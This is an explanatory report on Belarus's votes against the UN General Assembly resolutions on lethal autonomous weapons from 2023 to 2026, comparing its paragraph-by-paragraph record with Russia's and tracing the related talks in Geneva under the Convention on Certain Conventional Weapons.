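# Belarus's votes against the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

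## What did the resolutions ask for, and how did Belarus vote?

The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, 78/241, in December 2023 and its second, 79/62, in December 2024. More than 150 states voted for each, and only Belarus and Russia voted against both. Both texts were mild. The Assembly used 78/241 to request a report from the Secretary-General, the head of the UN's staff, and 79/62 to arrange informal talks about that report.

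Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which critics call "killer robots", are weapons that select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. Sensors and software determine where, when and against what they apply force. Human Rights Watch (2024), an advocacy organisation that wants a treaty on these weapons, notes that some have existed for years, though within narrow limits on the type of target, the area and the length of time they operate. It is concerned that advances in artificial intelligence are loosening those limits.

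States voted on both resolutions without an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Iran gave the lack of a clear definition as its first reason for abstaining in 2023, as the verbatim record of the committee meeting shows (UN General Assembly, 2023). Agreement came only on 5 September 2026, when 128 countries settled on a text defining LAWS, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

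### The expert group in Geneva

That definition came out of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. States have discussed autonomous weapons at CCW meetings in Geneva since May 2014. The talks now take place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where delegations of diplomats, military officers, lawyers and technical specialists go through proposals line by line. The group's Dutch chair explained in a May 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Government of the Netherlands), that states that have not joined the CCW may attend only as observers.

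The group cannot make law, but in 2023 the CCW's parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". These elements are the building blocks of a possible agreement, which could be a treaty protocol or something weaker. Since 2024 the Dutch chair has drafted and revised them in a document delegates call the rolling text. More than 70 states now support it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

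Seventy supporters are not enough to pass a proposal, because the CCW's parties decide by consensus. One objection blocks a proposal even if every other party supports it, and there is no vote to fall back on. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes the lack of results in Geneva to this rule, and the organisation has named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that repeatedly used it to block proposals for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns on this issue, but how the rule works is not in dispute, and Russia openly defends it. In November 2026 the parties did agree to hold talks aimed at regulation by 2028, as Reuters reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but they did not settle whether the result would be binding.

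### The route through the General Assembly

In the General Assembly a lone objector can stop nothing. All 193 UN members have a vote there, and a majority carries a resolution.

A draft resolution on disarmament goes through two votes. Its sponsors first submit it to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which includes every member state. If the committee approves the draft, it recommends adoption in a report to the Assembly, and the full Assembly, known as the plenary, takes the final vote some weeks later. Austria and 42 co-sponsors submitted the draft of resolution 78/241, which the committee approved on 1 November 2023 and the plenary adopted on 22 December. Because the same states can vote at both stages, comparing the two voting lists shows which states changed position and which missed a vote.

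Under the UN Charter, resolutions of this kind are recommendations that do not bind states, so a government's vote does not change its legal duties. The Assembly can, however, give instructions to the UN's own staff and set its own agenda, and most of what it did in 78/241 and 79/62 falls under those two powers. By contrast, a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one, creates obligations, but only for the states that choose to join it.

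### What the Assembly asked for in 2023

UN General Assembly resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), has nine preambular paragraphs, which set out the background, and four operative paragraphs, which request or decide something.

1. The Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the challenges that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva.
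2. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report on the full range of them at the next annual session.
3. It asked him to invite views from international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry as well, and to annex them to the report.
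4. It put an item on lethal autonomous weapons systems on the provisional agenda of that next session.

The four paragraphs do not prohibit a weapon, suspend its development or convene a negotiation. The phrase "legally binding instrument" does not appear in the document. The preamble expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to armed groups, but also says that new technologies might in some circumstances help to protect civilians better. The strongest legal statement is that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons.

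Secretary-General António Guterres released his report in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the International Committee of the Red Cross and civil society groups, by Human Rights Watch's count.

### What the Assembly added in 2024

The main new element in resolution 79/62 was the Assembly's decision to convene "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 on the Secretary-General's report. In the wording quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the consultations were to run "in full complementarity with" the mandate of the expert group in Geneva and to further understanding of the issues, including proposals that the group had not yet discussed in detail. 96 states took part in them on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 nongovernmental organisations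 that campaigns for a treaty.

Resolution 79/62 did not endorse calls for a treaty or create a new prohibition, although two passages could suggest otherwise. In one, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to conclude a legally binding instrument urgently, but it took no operative step in response. The other covers weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. According to the UN press release on the committee stage, *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, such weapons, including autonomous ones, "must not be used". This is the closest either resolution comes to a prohibition, but the Assembly was reaffirming a rule that already applied to every weapon, and it did not identify any autonomous system that breaks it.

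The sponsors had wanted a stronger text. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, reports that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who was a key figure in the drafting, regretted that the text authorised only two days of consultations and lacked a more explicit focus on regulation. Human Rights Watch attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to vigorous opposition from a few states, "notably the United States".

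The United States voted for both resolutions. Its delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that the time was not right to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and that the United States did not support a process parallel to the one in Geneva. She said she still supported the draft because the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group. A government could therefore oppose a treaty, prefer the Geneva process and still vote yes, which makes the few no votes stand out more.

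### The votes

The UN roll calls for the plenary votes, the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), list every state. The verbatim record of the 2023 committee vote also lists every state. The 2024 committee result comes from the UN press release, which names the opponents but not the abstainers.

The table also covers resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, and the draft of autumn 2026. The 2025 plenary figures are from another press release, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The committee totals for 2025 and 2026 are from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. All the figures are for votes on whole texts, though the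 committee also voted separately on some single paragraphs.

| Text | Stage and date | For–against–abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | First Committee, 1 Nov 2023 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 78/241 | Plenary, 22 Dec 2023 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 | First Committee, 5 Nov 2024 | 161–3–13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 79/62 | Plenary, 2 Dec 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
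| 80/57 | First Committee, 6 Nov 2025 | 156–5–8 | Five states, names not established |
| 80/57 | Plenary, 1 Dec 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 draft | First Committee, autumn 2026 | 163 in favour | Not established |

Belarus voted no in all five votes for which a list of opponents exists. So did Russia, and no other state did.

Belarus and Russia were the only states to vote against both resolutions in the plenary. India voted against 78/241 in both the committee and the plenary in 2023, then abstained on 79/62 in the 2024 plenary. Mali also voted against 78/241 at both stages, but voted for 79/62. Niger voted against 78/241 in committee, abstained on it in the plenary, and voted for 79/62 in the 2024 plenary. North Korea abstained at both stages in 2023 and voted no at both in 2024.

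### Why the 2023 total fell

Between the committee and the plenary in 2023, support for the same text dropped from 164 votes to 152, mostly because some supporters did not vote the second time. Thirteen states that had voted yes in November cast no vote on 22 December, the last Friday before Christmas: the Bahamas, Belize, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. All thirteen voted for resolution 79/62 a year later. Only Madagascar and South Sudan changed their votes, from yes to abstention. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which are not on the committee's list, voted yes in the plenary, so the net fall was twelve.

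The rise from 152 yes votes in 2023 to a record 166 in 2024 calls for the same caution, because the number of absent states fell from 26 to nine. Human Rights Watch read the 2024 result as "wide and growing" support, but of the 21 states that voted yes in the 2024 plenary and had not done so in 2023, 17 had been absent the first time. Only four changed their vote: Mali from no, and Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates from abstention. As a share of all votes cast, including abstentions, support slipped from 91 to 90 per cent.

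Seven states that had voted for resolution 78/241 in 2023 abstained on 79/62 in 2024: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Belarus had voted against the 2023 text, while all its neighbours except Russia (Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine) voted for it. In 2024 none of its neighbours voted yes. The roll call does not record reasons, and an abstention is much weaker than a no vote, so the four neighbours' abstentions do not show that they sided with Belarus. But doubts about the 2024 text were not confined to Russia and its partners.

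### Resolution 80/57 and the 2026 draft

In resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, the Assembly pointed more directly towards a treaty but still did not open negotiations. It called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", which would take place in Geneva under the consensus rule. It encouraged states to hold further exchanges but, unlike the year before, did not schedule consultations in New York, an omission that Stop Killer Robots called unfortunate. In the preamble, it also stressed the role of humans in the use of force as a condition of responsibility and accountability.

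Belarus voted no again in the plenary on 1 December 2025, one of six states to do so. The United States and Burundi also voted no, after supporting both earlier resolutions, and Israel moved from abstention to no. North Korea voted no, as it had in 2024. The American reversal matters most for how Belarus's position looks from outside, because no major Western military power had voted no with Belarus in the two earlier years. India neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so it either voted yes or did not vote. Poland abstained again, and Argentina abstained after supporting both earlier resolutions.

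In the First Committee, 163 states voted for the 2026 draft, seven more than in 2025. That total does not show how Belarus voted or which other states voted against. It is also unclear whether the plenary had voted on the draft by 5 December 2026. In the three previous years, the plenary voted between 1 and 22 December.

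## What reasons have Belarus and Russia given?

Russia explained its votes against both resolutions at length. There is no known comparable explanation from Belarus. In its closest public statement, from November 2025, Belarus discussed a different draft resolution, on military uses of artificial intelligence, on which it abstained.

### What Belarus has said

Delegations in the First Committee can explain their votes just before or just after voting. On 1 November 2023, Russia, Iran and the United States did so before the vote on the autonomous weapons draft, and Belarus did not. Belarus was also not among the last twenty delegations to explain their votes afterwards, from South Korea to Syria, according to the United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). It is unclear whether Belarus explained its no vote in 2024.

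Belarus's *Разъяснение мотивов голосования до голосования по кластеру 5* (2025), a Russian-language explanation of vote dated 6 November, addresses draft L.46 on artificial intelligence in the military domain, a wider subject than weapons that select their own targets. Belarus said it would abstain on the whole text and on every paragraph put to a vote, as it had in 2024, and that its reasons had not changed. It said the draft lacked clear definitions of key concepts, which left room for ambiguous readings, and did not distinguish between the fields in which states might regulate AI, such as conventional, chemical and biological weapons or outer space. Belarus also wanted states to settle these questions in existing forums, naming the CCW's expert group and then the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body in New York in which all UN members sit.

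Belarus's reasons for abstaining on the military AI draft do not fit its votes on autonomous weapons well. They do not by themselves explain why it went further and voted against resolution 80/57 in the plenary a few weeks later. That resolution also left the main work in Geneva, so a government that mainly wanted to keep it there had little to object to, unless it also disliked the reference to future negotiations.

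Belarus preferred existing forums to a new one, and one of the two it named meets in New York, so it was not simply defending Geneva against New York. The main new element of what appears to be the same military AI draft was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of a sponsor's introduction. Egypt, which voted for resolution 78/241, had itself urged in 2023 that the Disarmament Commission take up autonomous weapons.

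Belarus did not mention autonomous weapons in two other debates in October 2025 where the subject might have come up. Its conventional weapons speech of 24 October, *Тематическая дискуссия («Обычные вооружения»)*, was about arms registers, small arms and two European security treaties. In its statement to the committee's general debate that month, *Общая дискуссия* (2025), Belarus warned that new types of weapons could change the strategic balance and called an arms race in this century madness. It also supported legally binding rules for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and a universal treaty to protect states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack. Belarus therefore has no general objection to binding instruments. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry reported that, at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, Belarus highlighted a ban on new weapons of mass destruction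 as a priority for 2026.

At a UN Security Council debate on 25 September 2025, Belarusian Foreign Minister Maxim Ryzhenkov said that AI offered great opportunities but posed serious risks if it escaped human control, and he objected to a technological division of the world, according to his ministry's *Minister of Foreign Affairs of Belarus M.Ryzhenkov takes part* (2025). His concern about AI in general is compatible with wanting rules on autonomous weapons and also with rejecting a particular UN process for writing them.

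Belarus spoke at least once at a CCW meeting during this period, on 15 November 2024, while the parties were arguing over their final report and after Russia had intervened five times. The speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) does not include what its delegate said. It is unclear whether Belarus spoke at the New York consultations of May 2025 or sent its views for the Secretary-General's 2024 report.

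### Russia's argument about the forum

Belarus has not publicly adopted Russia's reasons to explain its own votes. The Russian delegate, Mr Belousov, told the First Committee in 2023 that the CCW group was "the only and best forum" for the subject. He believed that the sponsors meant to move the discussion to the United Nations and undermine a group that was working well. He said that all the key states developing the technology took part in the group, and that it balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The group also worked by consensus, which he wanted to keep.

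He said Russia would vote in line with this complaint. In separate votes, it would oppose two paragraphs, one inviting views from civil society and other organisations and one putting the subject on the Assembly's next agenda, but abstain on the request for a report from the Secretary-General.

A year later Russia objected more specifically to the informal consultations that the Assembly was about to schedule for 2025. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate accused the sponsors of opening a parallel track "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity of discussions". He saw no "added value" in the consultations, because the expert group already covered the legal, technical and military questions and was open to states outside the CCW. He also said that talks in a second venue could damage the group's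 efforts to reach consensus.

Supporters of the resolutions disagreed with Russia about inclusivity. Indonesia called the 2023 draft a crucial step towards a dialogue that involved states outside the CCW. The convention has 128 parties, so roughly a third of the UN's members are outside it and have no part in the expert group's decisions. Brazil, which chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, agreed with Russia that observers and nongovernmental organisations were active in it, but thought it might benefit from "fresher views coming from a wider audience". Egypt said progress in Geneva had been minimal because some states believed they could keep absolute dominance in these technologies and therefore resisted fair rules.

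The sponsors' intentions are harder to establish. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2023), Switzerland, an early sponsor, said it wanted to "provide the CCW with the necessary impetus to start negotiations". This contradicts the charge that the sponsors aimed to replace the Geneva group. It also confirms that at least one sponsor hoped the resolution would lead to negotiations, which Russia did not want in any forum.

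Other states shared Russia's preference for the Geneva talks, but some, including the United States, still voted yes. Australia's delegate took almost the same position as the United States, saying that the time was "not yet right" for a treaty and that parallel processes would be harmful, but that the Secretary-General's report could add impetus to the Geneva talks. Poland voted yes because it was satisfied that the draft tied the subject to the expert group. China abstained because it feared that discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing process. Of the states that explained their votes in these terms, only India joined Russia in voting no.

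These governments all wanted the CCW to remain central, but they disagreed over whether a report and an agenda item amounted to a rival process. On the texts alone, the argument that they did was weak in 2023. It was somewhat stronger in 2024, when the Assembly scheduled meetings.

Russia's prediction can now be checked against events. The consultations took place in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations. The chair of the Geneva group briefed the participants, and the Government of the Netherlands published his speech. Sixteen months after the consultations, the group adopted its final report by consensus, following 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

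Russia welcomed that report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The New York talks therefore did not stop the expert group from reaching consensus, though nothing shows that they helped. But Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations.

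### Advantages, ethics and existing law

Russia's other objections concern the weapons themselves. In both years it complained that the drafts emphasized the dangers of autonomous systems and left out the benefits. It argued that these systems can perform some tasks better than human operators and make fewer errors. In 2023 its delegate added that presentations to the expert group had used concrete examples to show how useful the systems were for defence, against terrorists and against mines. He named no system and gave no figures, so readers cannot check the comparison with human operators from his statement.

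The complaint about balance is also overstated, since the General Assembly mentioned a possible benefit to civilians in resolution 78/241. The Secretary-General's 2024 report to the Assembly covered "potential benefits" alongside challenges and concerns. South Korea, like Russia, asked for a balanced treatment of benefits and risks, but it voted yes.

Better performance, such as a lower error rate, would not answer every objection. Egypt's delegate was willing to assume that an algorithm could work out what humanitarian law permits, but he argued that "it can never determine what is ethical" and that a human being must remain responsible for the use of lethal force.

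Russia rejects the weight that Egypt and others give to ethics. It said in 2023 that there was no reason to treat the principles of humanity, the demands of public conscience and human rights as "the absolute and sole condition" for restricting a type of weapon. Its objection was that these principles are not enough to justify a ban, not that they don't matter. The references to humanity and public conscience echo the Martens clause, a long-standing passage of humanitarian law for cases that no treaty covers, which also appears in the CCW's preamble.

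But neither resolution contains that claim. Even the passage in 79/62 about weapons that "must not be used" is based on humanitarian law, not on ethics or human rights. Iran, which abstained, objected more narrowly that human rights did not belong in a First Committee text.

In 2024 Russia also objected that the sponsors had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems" interchangeably. It thought this could cause legal uncertainty and complicate the expert group's search for a common description. The objection has some merit. China had complained in 2023 that the two terms were different concepts, and Israel warned that dropping "lethal" would widen the debate and slow it down. Both abstained that year. The objection has been much weaker since September 2026, when the expert group agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems.

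Russia's most far-reaching argument is that existing law is enough. Its delegate said in 2023 that international law, including humanitarian law, applied fully to autonomous weapons and needed no updating. He opposed any legally binding instrument or moratorium on developing or using the weapons. In 2024 Russia again rejected "artificial prohibitions" and deadlines, and said that every concern should be addressed first of all by complying with existing law.

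Hardly anyone disputes that international law applies to these weapons, and Türkiye and Israel, which abstained in 2023, also thought humanitarian law sufficient. States disagree mainly over what the law requires of someone who deploys a weapon without choosing each target. Australia, which did not advocate an early treaty, said in 2023 that states had to clarify this before they could negotiate one. In 2026 the United States told the preparatory meeting that the expert group still needed time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review systems they have modified.

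Russia accepts that human control matters for compliance, but at the same meeting its delegate said that states should decide for themselves what form that control takes. Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that without common rules each country would develop its own approach and interpretation, which would weaken the law. Russia's position is coherent if governments can be trusted to read general rules in similar and reasonably strict ways, but Russia gave no reason to expect that they will.

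This argument is also weak as an explanation of the votes, because neither resolution committed anyone to a treaty. Russia voted against them because it thought the process was heading toward one. It had grounds for that suspicion, since Spain, for one, told the First Committee in October 2023 that the ultimate goal was to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

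If the CCW is the only proper forum, Russia's conduct there matters a good deal. The Seventh Review Conference, at which the parties set the convention's work for the next five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Sri Lanka asked for a mandate to negotiate, while Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

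Russia also disputed nongovernmental organisations' right to speak. Its delegate had told the opening session in September that the rules of procedure gave them no automatic right to do so in plenary meetings. He accused observers of making politicised attacks on states in 2022 and 2023, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He let the preparatory meeting go ahead on condition that the organisations kept to their specialities and accused no one.

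On the eve of the conference, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to observer organisations, including the European Union, speaking. The next day, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observer rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). Two years earlier, Russia had told the First Committee that talks in New York were unnecessary because the Geneva group was open to everyone interested, including international organisations. It had qualified this by referring to the rules of procedure, but in practice it was now disputing how much those rules allowed.

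Delegations fought longer over the mandate. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold sympathises with the treaty's supporters and relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on. Supporters then gave up the commitment to a protocol step by step. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they were proposing only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving open whether it would be binding.

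Russia reportedly objected even to that. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian team had claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (Euronews, 2026) also identified Russia as the state holding up the talks, but Løvold partly blames the United States for weakening the text.

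The parties agreed in the end to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. They have not decided what legal force it will have. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate instead, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

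The outcome gives some support to Russia's case for Geneva. The CCW has produced an agreed characterisation of the weapons and a programme of work that includes Russia, the United States, China and India. A treaty negotiated elsewhere might not include the states most likely to build these weapons. But Russia accepts only the CCW as a venue, and at the conference it used the consensus rule to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate. A state can favour the CCW and still want negotiations. In September, South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere and, in the same speech, asked the CCW to start negotiating.

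It is unclear what Belarus said or did at the conference. Arete News tagged its report on the opening day with Belarus, Cuba, Peru, Ukraine and more than a dozen other countries and organisations, but the tag does not show that Belarus backed Russia's objection or even spoke.

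## How closely does Belarus's record match Russia's?

Belarus has voted almost identically to Russia on autonomous weapons. From 2023 to 2025 the First Committee voted separately on 41 paragraphs of the three drafts, and Belarus cast the same vote as Russia on 37 of them. On the other four, Russia voted no and Belarus abstained. But Belarus has voted differently from Russia on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear testing and military AI.

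Any delegation can ask the committee for a separate vote on one paragraph before the vote on the whole draft. This lets a state object to part of the text and still support the resolution. Separate votes are more useful than final votes for comparing Belarus with Russia, because two governments that reject the same resolution may object to different parts of it.

### The eleven votes of 1 November 2023

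The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the draft of resolution 78/241. Belarus and Russia voted alike every time, according to the UN record of the meeting.

| Paragraph | Subject | Belarus and Russia | Others voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law applies to autonomous weapons | Abstained | India |
| Preambular 3 | Challenges raised by AI and autonomy in weapons | Abstained | None |
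| Preambular 4 | Risks of an arms race, easier resort to conflict and proliferation | Abstained | India |
| Preambular 6 | Human rights | No | India, Mali, North Korea |
| Preambular 7 | International and regional conferences on the subject | No | Mali, North Korea |
| Preambular 8 | Contributions of international organisations, civil society and others | Abstained | None |
| Preambular 9 | The Secretary-General's efforts | Abstained | None |
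| Operative 1 | Urgent need to address the challenges | Abstained | None |
| Operative 2 | Report by the Secretary-General | Abstained | None |
| Operative 3 | Inviting views from civil society, industry and others | No | Mali |
| Operative 4 | Place on the next session's agenda | No | Mali |

The seven shared abstentions are weak evidence of a link. Iran, Israel, Niger, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs, so each of them also agreed with Russia seven times. That agreement does not show that Israel and Iran coordinated with Russia or with each other.

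The no votes on four paragraphs are more informative, because so few states cast them. More than 145 states supported each paragraph. Only Belarus, Mali and Russia opposed the invitation to civil society and the agenda item, the parts of the draft that did most to widen the discussion and keep it going in New York.

India also voted against the whole draft and wanted the subject to stay in the expert group in Geneva, but it matched Russia on only five of the eleven paragraphs. It opposed the paragraph on international law, on which Russia abstained, and abstained on the agenda item, which Russia opposed. A government could therefore share Russia's preference for Geneva without voting exactly as Russia did.

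Mali voted the same way as Russia on all eleven paragraphs, although the two countries have no treaty of union. Any delegation in the room could have done so without a private arrangement, because the Russian delegate spoke first that morning and announced how Russia would vote on every paragraph.

### The paragraph votes of 2024 and 2025

The committee voted separately on nineteen paragraphs of the draft of resolution 79/62. Belarus voted the same way as Russia on seventeen of them, according to the United Nations report that lists the votes. Russia opposed ten paragraphs, and Belarus joined it on eight: preambular paragraphs 9 and 10 and operative paragraphs 7 to 12. They were the only two states to vote against preambular paragraph 9 and operative paragraph 12. Israel and Poland also opposed operative paragraph 9, which, as the Russian Foreign Ministry noted in its explanation, provided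 for the New York consultations.

Poland voted no on six of the ten paragraphs that Russia opposed. It is a NATO member and supports Ukraine, so it's hard to imagine that it was following Russia. North Korea, which voted against the draft as a whole, opposed only one of those ten paragraphs. Mali, whose record had been identical to Russia's a year earlier, did not vote on any of the nineteen paragraphs and then voted for the resolution.

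Belarus abstained on preambular paragraphs 1 and 13, which Russia opposed. Paragraph 13 was probably about the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, since the nineteen states that abstained on it included the United States and Australia, both reluctant to start treaty negotiations. If so, Belarus did not vote against a passage that Russia had strong reason to reject, although Poland did.

The pattern was similar in 2025. The committee voted on eleven paragraphs, and the United Nations list of votes shows that Belarus and Russia voted the same way on nine. Russia opposed five paragraphs and Belarus three. On preambular paragraph 8, they again cast the only two votes against. The same list shows that only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the whole draft in committee. Burundi abstained then but voted against it in the plenary.

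In both years, Russia was the only state to vote against the first preambular paragraph, and Belarus abstained. Because the difference recurred, it looks deliberate rather than a voting mistake, so Belarus apparently does not simply copy Russia's votes. The differences are small, however. Belarus never took a stronger position against a paragraph than Russia did, and it did not vote for any of the 41 paragraphs.

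### Where Belarus and Russia part

The gaps are wider on other disarmament subjects. The table gives examples from the committee votes; it is not a full count of disagreements.

| Subject | Year | Belarus | Russia | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-ban treaty | 2023 | Yes | No | 161–1–16 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2023 | Abstained | No | 139–1–35 |
| Military AI | 2024 | Abstained | No | 165–2–6 |
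| Treaty on fissile material for nuclear weapons | 2024 | Yes | Abstained | 173–2–8 |
| Nuclear-test-ban treaty (preambular paragraph 2) | 2025 | Yes | No | 164–1–1 |
| Military AI | 2025 | Abstained | No | 163–5–5 |

The committee voted on mines and cluster munitions at the same meeting as its 2023 vote on autonomous weapons. It held 21 recorded votes that morning, on whole drafts and single paragraphs, and Belarus and Russia agreed on 19. The two exceptions concerned treaties that ban a conventional weapon outright.

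Belarus has an obvious reason to support the mine-ban treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention. It joined in 2003 and is therefore bound not to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined. If Belarus had voted with Russia, it would have opposed implementing a treaty it has promised to carry out.

Belarus also defends the treaty in public, though not in a way that would trouble Russia. Its delegate told the treaty's review conference in November 2024 that reports of possible transfers of mines during an armed conflict, in violation of the convention, were very worrying, and that such transfers must not set a legal precedent. The delegate named no state, but only a party can violate the convention, and Russia is not a party. Days earlier, the United States had announced that it would supply such mines to Ukraine, which is a party.

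Belarus abstained in the vote on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, while Russia cast the only vote against. Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the United States also abstained. Treaty commitments do not explain Belarus's abstention, because neither Belarus nor Russia has joined the convention that bans these weapons, and Belarus was legally free to vote no.

Belarus and Russia differ on nuclear testing, as they do on mines. Belarus has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whereas Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2025, Russia cast the only vote against the second preambular paragraph of the annual resolution on the treaty, while Belarus and 163 other states voted for the paragraph. In both 2024 and 2025, Belarus also supported a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, while Russia abstained.

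The vote on military AI is the closest comparison, because the subject is closely related to autonomous weapons and Belarus had no treaty obligations on it. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed the first resolution on military AI, and Belarus was one of six states that abstained, according to the United Nations. The resolution asked for a report focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

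The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2025 version, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Belarus had announced that it would abstain throughout, which covered fourteen separate paragraph votes tallied in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). That page lists an explanation by Belarus for the military AI draft but none for the autonomous weapons draft, which the committee approved the same day.

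Belarus abstained two years in a row when Russia voted against a resolution on military technology, so it evidently could decline to join Russia's opposition. It could also have abstained on the autonomous weapons resolutions, but it voted against them.

### Belarus's own resolution on new weapons

Belarus also sponsors a resolution on weapons that do not exist yet. Its full title begins *Prohibition of the Development and Production of New Types of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The First Committee approved the latest version in November 2026 with the support of 177 countries, according to *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, a report by the Belarusian state publisher SB News that relies on the Foreign Ministry. Russia, China, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the twenty countries that co-authored the resolution with Belarus.

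The resolution comes before the Assembly every three years and does not itself ban anything. In earlier versions, the Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament to keep the subject under review and to recommend negotiations if someone identified a new type of weapon of mass destruction. The conference works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block such a recommendation.

The resolution therefore rules out the explanation that Belarus's votes reflect an objection in principle to restricting weapons before they are in wide use. For decades, Belarus has asked other governments to accept such early restrictions. It can still consistently argue that autonomous weapons are a different case. The UN category of weapons of mass destruction covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. A weapon is autonomous because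 of how it selects a target, and most autonomous weapons would cause far less destruction than a nuclear bomb.

Russia also supports the preventive ban that Belarus sponsors, so the sponsorship is little evidence of how Belarus would treat a ban that Russia opposed. The fissile material votes are somewhat better evidence because Belarus voted yes without Russia, although Russia abstained rather than voting no. Belarus has also co-sponsored Russian drafts, including one in 2025 on preventing an arms race in outer space, which the United States and most of Europe voted against.

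### Why do the votes match?

Dependence on Russia is the most obvious explanation. Belarus let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory and supplied Russia with arms, as the independent Belarusian news agency Pozirk notes in *Belarus votes against UN resolution on peace in Ukraine* (2026). In February 2026, Belarus was one of twelve states that voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire. Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, the other members of the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization, abstained.

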